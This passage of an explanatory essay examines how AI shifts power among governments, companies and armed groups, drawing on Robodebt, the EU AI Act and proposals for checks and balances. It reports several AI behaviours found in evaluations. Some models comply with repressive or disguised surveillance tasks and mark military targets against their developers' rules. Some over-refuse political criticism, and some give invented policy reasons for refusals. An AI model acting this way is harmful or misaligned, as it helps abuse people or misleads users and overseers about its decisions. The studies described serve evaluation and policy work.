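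The armed group may be the quickest to reverse its refusal of a loan. A cousin who knows the commander could get the loan approved the same afternoon, but a family without such a cousin has no procedure to use. A group that puts fighters' families first, as Hezbollah does in some programmes, may also prefer not to say why it refused. If the parents complain too loudly, they may also lose the group's protection, and a rival lender may be afraid to operate in the area.

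In all three cases, AI adds a difficulty because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its decision. The model also cannot resign or pay a fine, so someone who can face those consequences has to check that the stated reasons are the real ones and answer for them.

### When a lawful government gets it wrong

Australia had everything listed in the government column, which looks the strongest, and still ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Robodebt used a simple automated calculation, not modern AI. The calculation relied on "income averaging", which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year.

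Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six. If the government averages her income over the year, it counts her as earning A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and so calculates a debt for benefits she was entitled to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, concluded that the government's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

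APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's banking regulator, dates heavy public criticism of Robodebt to the end of 2016, but the government kept using income averaging until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal had ruled against the method in numerous cases by then. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept sending notices to others.

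The ombudsman's 2017 investigation failed for a different reason. A forum can't judge conduct properly if the people who answer its questions lie. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent member of parliament, reports that one, a former senior official, had intentionally misled the ombudsman. The other had misled officials who were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015.

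While a legal challenge was before the Federal Court, the government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts on the basis of averaging alone. Eight days later the court found a Robodebt demand unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action brought by victims. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that A$112 million of the settlement was compensation for 400,000 people, an average of about A$280 each. The rest of the settlement repaid or cancelled unlawful debts. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

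Voters acted more slowly, re-electing the government in May 2019, while the scheme was still running, and removing it in 2022. The new government had promised a royal commission, which took evidence from 115 witnesses and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports. Nobody will face criminal charges over the NACC's findings, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The NACC cleared the other four people of corruption, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who started the scheme as social services minister.

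Robodebt broke the law, but the Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests that following the law is not enough to make a provider legitimate. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often made them repay a whole year's benefits because of a small paperwork mistake. Its risk-scoring software used nationality as one factor. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019, so parents who went to court could lose even when their treatment was plainly disproportionate.

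Journalists, two persistent members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the parents exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the next election and stayed in office. The government promised the victims at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for a full settlement.

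Both governments eventually stopped because people they did not control could investigate, publish and rule against them. That took years, and by then some families had lost their homes or savings. An armed group that made the same mistake would face no comparable check in its own territory and might never have to admit it.

### What happens to the people who stay

The best defence of non-state provision is that people need help now. When Lebanon's banks stopped lending, a family told not to borrow from Hezbollah's lender would still have needed money for an operation. A government that has left people without a clinic has little standing to demand that they wait for one. A competing service may also embarrass the government into improving its own.

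The state doesn't always lose support when other organisations provide services. Nixon and Mallett report that in parts of South Sudan, people gave the government credit for enabling or coordinating services that others provided. Similarly, in the consortium's survey in Nepal, around 40% of people used private clinics, yet satisfaction with healthcare had no significant effect on the state's legitimacy.

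Hirschman gave a reason to worry about the people who keep using a public service after others leave. In Nigeria in the 1960s, the railway worked badly even on long routes where it should have beaten lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of fighting for a better railway. Losing them did not force the railway to improve, because it could rely on public money.

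The same could happen to a public school. Suppose 50 of its 500 families regularly press the head teacher for improvements, and 40 of them leave for a new AI-based school. The school has lost 8% of its families but 80% of those who pressed for improvements. If its budget depends on pupil numbers, it has also lost money, while costs such as heating stay about the same.

Departures could also help the pupils who remain by making their classes smaller. The result depends on who leaves and what happens to the budget. Cheap AI would let many more families leave than private schools do now, but those without electricity or a phone would have to stay, and they may be the least able to make officials listen. Many families would probably leave only partly. A child who uses an AI tutor in the evening still goes to school in the morning, so her parents still have a reason to complain about the school.

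There is little direct evidence on how public services in weak states change when people leave them for other providers. The closest finding in Mcloughlin's review comes from Zambia, where people who credited non-state organisations with providing services had less confidence in the government and were less willing to pay taxes and obey regulations. If non-state provision causes this, it could leave the government with less money to serve those who still depend on it. But people who already distrust the government may also be more likely to credit non-state organisations.

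A movement that treats patients whom the state has abandoned has a strong claim to continue, even if its work harms public services. That harm is a reason to improve public services, but it hardly justifies closing the only clinic that works. However, good results don't give the movement a right to tax its patients or punish them for criticising it.

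## What could keep both kinds of power in check?

Governments, companies and armed groups need different limits. A court that can overrule a welfare office cannot help someone who borrows from a militia, and sanctions on a militia do not protect anyone from the police. Some of these limits conflict, because disarming a militia takes a government strong enough to jail its own critics.

### What European law bans

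The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets some of the broadest legal limits on AI surveillance. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character over time and then penalising them in an unrelated part of life, or out of proportion to what they did. The ban applies to public and private bodies, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. For example, a housing office would break it by cutting a tenant's benefit because of her social media posts. The ban would not stop the office from using software to check whether she had declared her income, so a system like Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck would be regulated but not banned.

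The Act also bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police setting up mobile cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. But the Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets police scan crowds to prevent a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

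Police can still apply facial recognition to recordings. For example, they could film a protest on Saturday and identify the marchers on Monday. The EU AI Act regulates this as a "high-risk" use rather than banning it, but its rules for such uses have not yet taken effect because an amending law postponed them in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives most of the new timetable.

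| Part of the AI Act | Takes effect |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring, most live facial recognition by police and six other practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for enforcing those bans | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in credit, education, policing and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
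| Final deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 |

The bans are almost two years old, but there is little evidence yet of what they have changed. The European Commission noted in a review that member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, including the police. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes, and a government could stretch that exemption to cover the surveillance of protesters.

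US law has a different gap, which still lets agencies buy location records from data brokers, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get such records from a phone company. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop these purchases, but the Senate let it lapse. Even under a ban, an agency could pay a contractor that already holds the records to search them and report the results. A better law would require a warrant to search the records, whoever owns them.

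### Orders that need several people

If AI lets a ruler act with fewer helpers, the law can require that some people stay involved. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems forbid anyone to act on a remote biometric match until at least two competent people have checked it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* summary. These rules won't apply until December 2027. *Article 14* also lets countries drop the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention, if the requirement is disproportionate under their law.

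A second check is useful only if the second person actually examines the evidence. Suppose an officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If a colleague is equally careful and works independently, only 1% get past both. If the colleague copies the first officer's decision half the time, 5.5% get through. The two should therefore see the evidence separately, and preferably answer to different superiors.

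It also matters which step needs a second person. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch. Forethought proposes a limit higher up the chain of command, so that no single person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Requiring a second person's approval would be awkward in air defence, where a commander may have two minutes to respond. It would cause very few problems for mass arrests or cutting off a city's internet, which can nearly always wait.

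### AI that refuses

Developers can also train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested how five leading models responded to 138 authoritarian requests. Some were explicit, such as a request for a system to disrupt protests and identify their organisers by their faces. Others used euphemisms or were routine programming tasks for software with an obviously repressive purpose.

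Claude and ChatGPT refused every explicit request. Grok complied with half, and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. When the request was a programming task, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what the database was for. AI models did the scoring, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human judgements. Still, scoring errors would not easily explain such a large gap between the two kinds of request.

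The programming tasks are probably the more realistic test, because a ministry that wants to track dissidents is unlikely to tell a chatbot its purpose. It will have a contractor who gives an AI agent a list of bugs to fix.

Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses the test to train and evaluate its models, and that its Opus 4.8 model did better than earlier ones. Training on the test makes later scores harder to interpret, because a model may learn to recognise the scenarios. Hall therefore wants new scenarios that developers can't see in advance. Good behaviour on one test also may not carry over to another. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* cites the evaluation firm Vals AI, which reports that leading models marked military targets in images when asked, although Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude this way.

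Whoever controls a model can also change how it behaves. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that authoritarian standing instructions easily pushed 15 of 17 models towards more authoritarian answers. A government doesn't need to write such instructions if it uses a model that never refuses. *The Alignment Tax*, a Live in the Future blog post on later results from Hall's test, reports refusal rates of 91% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download. Hall concedes that a powerful official or the head of an AI company will always be able to get round a model's safeguards.

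Refusal is therefore a better check on a mayor or local police chief, who uses whatever software the office has bought, than on a head of state. It still has some value because many abuses start with local officials, like those in Henan who turned depositors' health codes red.

There is also a case against building models that refuse governments. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" might come from a library service or a secret police force, and the model often can't distinguish between them. Hall notes that a model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for ordinary administration, and that its refusals would amount to a private company overruling an elected government. Developers could reduce both problems by limiting refusals to plainly criminal acts, such as rigging a vote count, and publishing a list of those acts. Officials could then challenge a refusal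 in court.

### What the July 2026 test measured

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined whether AI models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The board is a group of outside experts that rules on what Meta removes from its platforms. Fortune's *Meta Oversight Board study* (2026), an Associated Press report on the study, ran under a headline that called chatbots perhaps the most perfect propaganda machine ever invented, a claim much broader than what the study measured.

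In March 2026 the board put seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for yes-or-no opinions, and two involved violence. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). With repeats, this produced 13,524 usable responses.

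The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the king of Thailand because of Thai law, although the request came from Australia. On the opinion questions, the models refused about equally often for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries than in permissive ones, usually because of the danger to the protester rather than sympathy for the regime.

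The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, which might be biased training data, deliberate rules or both. It tested only in English and queried the underlying models directly, so ordinary chatbot users may get different answers. The test also included no unlawful orders, so it can't show whether a model would help a dictator. It is relevant to safeguards because the caution that makes a model refuse a secret policeman may also make it refuse a protester. A developer who counts only refusals to help the secret police could report steady progress while the model became less useful to dissidents.

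The board wants AI companies to publish the demands they receive from governments and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. This would be a modest change, because Google and Meta already report some government requests to remove content from their older services.

### Strong AI for courts and oppositions

A ministry with thousands of AI agents can draft regulations faster than a parliamentary committee can read them. Forethought recommends sharing the most capable systems among several independent institutions and building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A court could use such a system to look for patterns across 40,000 benefit decisions. That kind of search might have exposed Robodebt's averaging error years earlier.

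British opposition parties have received public money for their parliamentary business since 1975, and a similar fund could pay for AI that the government's critics use. In 1995, by contrast, the US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment to save money.

Access to AI models would have to be independent of the government of the day. The American government may have had a good reason for its June 2026 order against Anthropic, since AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government acted because of a security weakness, which the company then fixed. But a government that can issue such orders could keep a model for its own departments and leave the opposition with an older one. A law could prevent this by guaranteeing courts and legislatures access to any general-purpose model that the executive uses. This would increase the risk of leaks, since more people would have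 access.

Forethought wants armed forces to use several independent AI providers, because if every drone in an army ran one company's model, a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty in it would affect them all. Using several providers also reduces any one company's hold over the government.

Competition between suppliers does not protect citizens from the government, however, and may make them less safe. Homeland Security News Wire's *From Oversight to Coercion*, an essay by a philosopher, notes that OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours of President Trump's order against Anthropic. A supplier that refuses to help with surveillance loses the contract, and the government can go ahead with another supplier. A country that wants lasting limits on surveillance has to put them in a law that binds every supplier.

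### Companies that people can't easily leave

A licence lets a government check a company before it lends, teaches or treats patients, and the government can revoke the licence afterwards. Utah already supervises AI prescribing this way. Kenya has required digital lenders to obtain a central bank licence since 2022, and its rules forbid them to pester a borrower's phone contacts about an unpaid loan. The EU's high-risk rules will cover AI that scores loan applicants or marks exams. According to Legal 500, under the draft guidelines a company can't avoid these rules just by having a person take part in the decision. The rules would probably apply to an AI tutor that decides which level a pupil may enter, but not to one that only answers algebra questions.

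Licensing has two drawbacks. It can entrench the large companies it was meant to restrain, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, a lender with a million customers pays 20 cents per customer, while one with 2,000 customers pays $100. A government can also refuse licences to schools and clinics run by its critics. Published criteria and a right to appeal to a court would make that harder, at least where the courts are independent.

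A family that is refused a loan for their daughter's operation would need an explanation and a quick appeal. European data protection law already gives people some rights to contest fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court extended this protection to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa.

A right to reasons is of little use if the reasons are invented. In the Oversight Board's test, some models declined to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, citing a supposed policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. A reviewer should test an explanation instead of trusting it. If a lender says it refused an applicant because of low income, the reviewer can raise the income in a copy of the application and see whether the decision changes.

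Portable records would make it easier to leave a provider. A market trader who has repaid 20 loans may have worked her way up from a $15 limit to $200, but a new lender that can't see her history will start her at $15 again. EU law gives people a right to take some of their data to another company. But records in a standard format are also easier for the police to combine, so the customer should decide which records move and who receives them.

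Some services are too important to stop overnight. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, a court put it into a special administration that kept about 1.5 million customers supplied until another company took over. An AI company that serves hospitals or schools could have a similar duty to give notice, hand over records and keep the existing service running for a fixed period. The buyer would also need a replacement it had already tested. A school, for example, could run an open-weight model for one day each term.

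The duty should cover only services the company already provides. Otherwise a government could use it to demand new ones, much as Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

A public alternative such as India's Unified Payments Interface also makes it easier to leave a provider, because customers can change payment apps and keep the same bank account. A bank-owned non-profit company runs the system under the central bank's supervision. A shared system makes dominance easier to undo, but it does not guarantee competition. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled more than 80% of the payments in 2024, and the operator has repeatedly postponed a 30% limit on any one app's share.

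Public systems can also give the state too much power over people. Indian authorities often cut off mobile internet during unrest, which stops most of these payments. A public AI tutor or clinic is safer as one option among several, because if it were the only one, the government could watch or exclude people as easily as a private monopolist could.

America's best-known state AI laws address none of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties that begin in New York in January 2027. If a school system couldn't function without one company's AI tutor, that would not count as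 an incident under either law.

### Replacing an armed group's clinic or lender

Sanctions freeze a group's assets and punish people who do business with it. They can reduce its income, but the group decides what to cut, and Hezbollah cut welfare before fighters' pay. Sanctions may also deter outsiders from helping people who live under the group. About 260,000 people died in the Somali famine of 2010–12, many of them in areas held by the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The group had expelled many aid agencies, and others feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if any of their aid reached al-Shabaab.

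In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. The exemption protects aid agencies more than it protects the customers of an armed group's own lender. It can also free up money for weapons. If donors pay for a $3 million clinic that the group would have funded anyway, the group has another $3 million to spend. If the group would have closed the clinic, the donors' money goes mainly to patients. Hezbollah's recent cuts suggest that a group short of money would often have closed such services, so the case for the exemption gets stronger as the sanctions begin to work.

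Closing an institution like Al-Qard al-Hassan without a replacement would punish borrowers whose jewellery is in its vault. To close it fairly, a state would first need an inventory of the gold and an independent receiver who could return each item once its owner had repaid the loan. The state would also have to protect small depositors, who might otherwise lose their savings along with Hezbollah's.

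Then people would need somewhere else to borrow. By its own count, the association lends roughly $280 million a year against gold. If a licensed lender made the same loans and lost 3% of the money, it would lose a little over $8 million a year, which even a poor government or a foreign donor could cover. It would be harder to persuade people to hand their gold to a licensed institution after Lebanon's banks locked them out of their savings. Paying hospitals on time would remove much of the need for a party's healthcare voucher.

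The replacement service has to be working before the old one closes, because broken promises like those in Medellín could make residents think worse of the state. New public clinics and schools could also hire the nurses and teachers who worked for the movement, provided they had not taken part in violence. Residents already know them, and barring them from work would give them a reason to stay loyal to the movement.

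### Limiting one power without feeding another

Many of these measures help one side by giving it power it can use against anyone. A register of borrowers helps a government pay compensation when it closes a militia's lender, but the police can also use it to identify the lender's customers. An open-weight model lets dissidents work without a company's permission, and a militia can use it in the same way.

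Moving power out of the state does not reliably make people freer either. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire (2026) reports that human rights abuses rose in about half of all autocracies, including Mexico and Malaysia, after they privatised companies and opened their economies. Many economists had expected such reforms to weaken repression. Kaire argues that party officials and generals feared losing influence to newly rich outsiders, and that where these insiders were strong enough to threaten the ruler, he attacked the opposition to keep them loyal. Kaire's evidence is about economic reform, not AI, but a dictator's allies could react the same way to independent groups that AI had made more capable.

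*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending checks and balances to advanced AI, which it treats as a fourth centre of power alongside people, the state and companies. It calls for institutions in which each of the four can restrain the others. The paper is right that separate laws on privacy, product safety and competition can miss a shift of power that spans all three areas. But if AI is treated as a separate actor, a ministry or company could blame the system for a decision that its own managers should have to answer for.

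A more practical approach is to spread power inside the state before spreading it outside. Giving a court or an opposition party strong AI limits the government without helping a militia. A rule that stops a health ministry from passing patients' records to the police does the same, and also makes public clinics more attractive to people who now use the militia's. A legislature can make emergency surveillance powers expire after, say, six months unless it renews them, so that the government can respond to an armed threat without keeping the powers after the threat has passed.

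Governments can also treat AI models differently depending on what they can do. A model good enough to teach algebra or advise a nurse adds little to a militia's firepower, so there is a good case for publishing it openly. The developer of a model that can find weaknesses in a country's power grid could reasonably limit it to vetted users, provided that the executive branch isn't the only one doing the vetting. This line will be hard to draw in practice, because one general-purpose model may be able to do both jobs, and people who have downloaded it can strip out the safeguards.

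Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues confine their proposals to liberal democracies, and most of the other proposals also need independent courts or a real legislature. A dissident in Moscow has neither, so an open-weight model on a laptop may be the only AI she can use that the government can't monitor or switch off. No rule can let her have that model while keeping it from an armed group. Developers have already published models that can teach and give basic medical advice, and nobody can recall them. Governments and developers can still decide what to do about more dangerous models.
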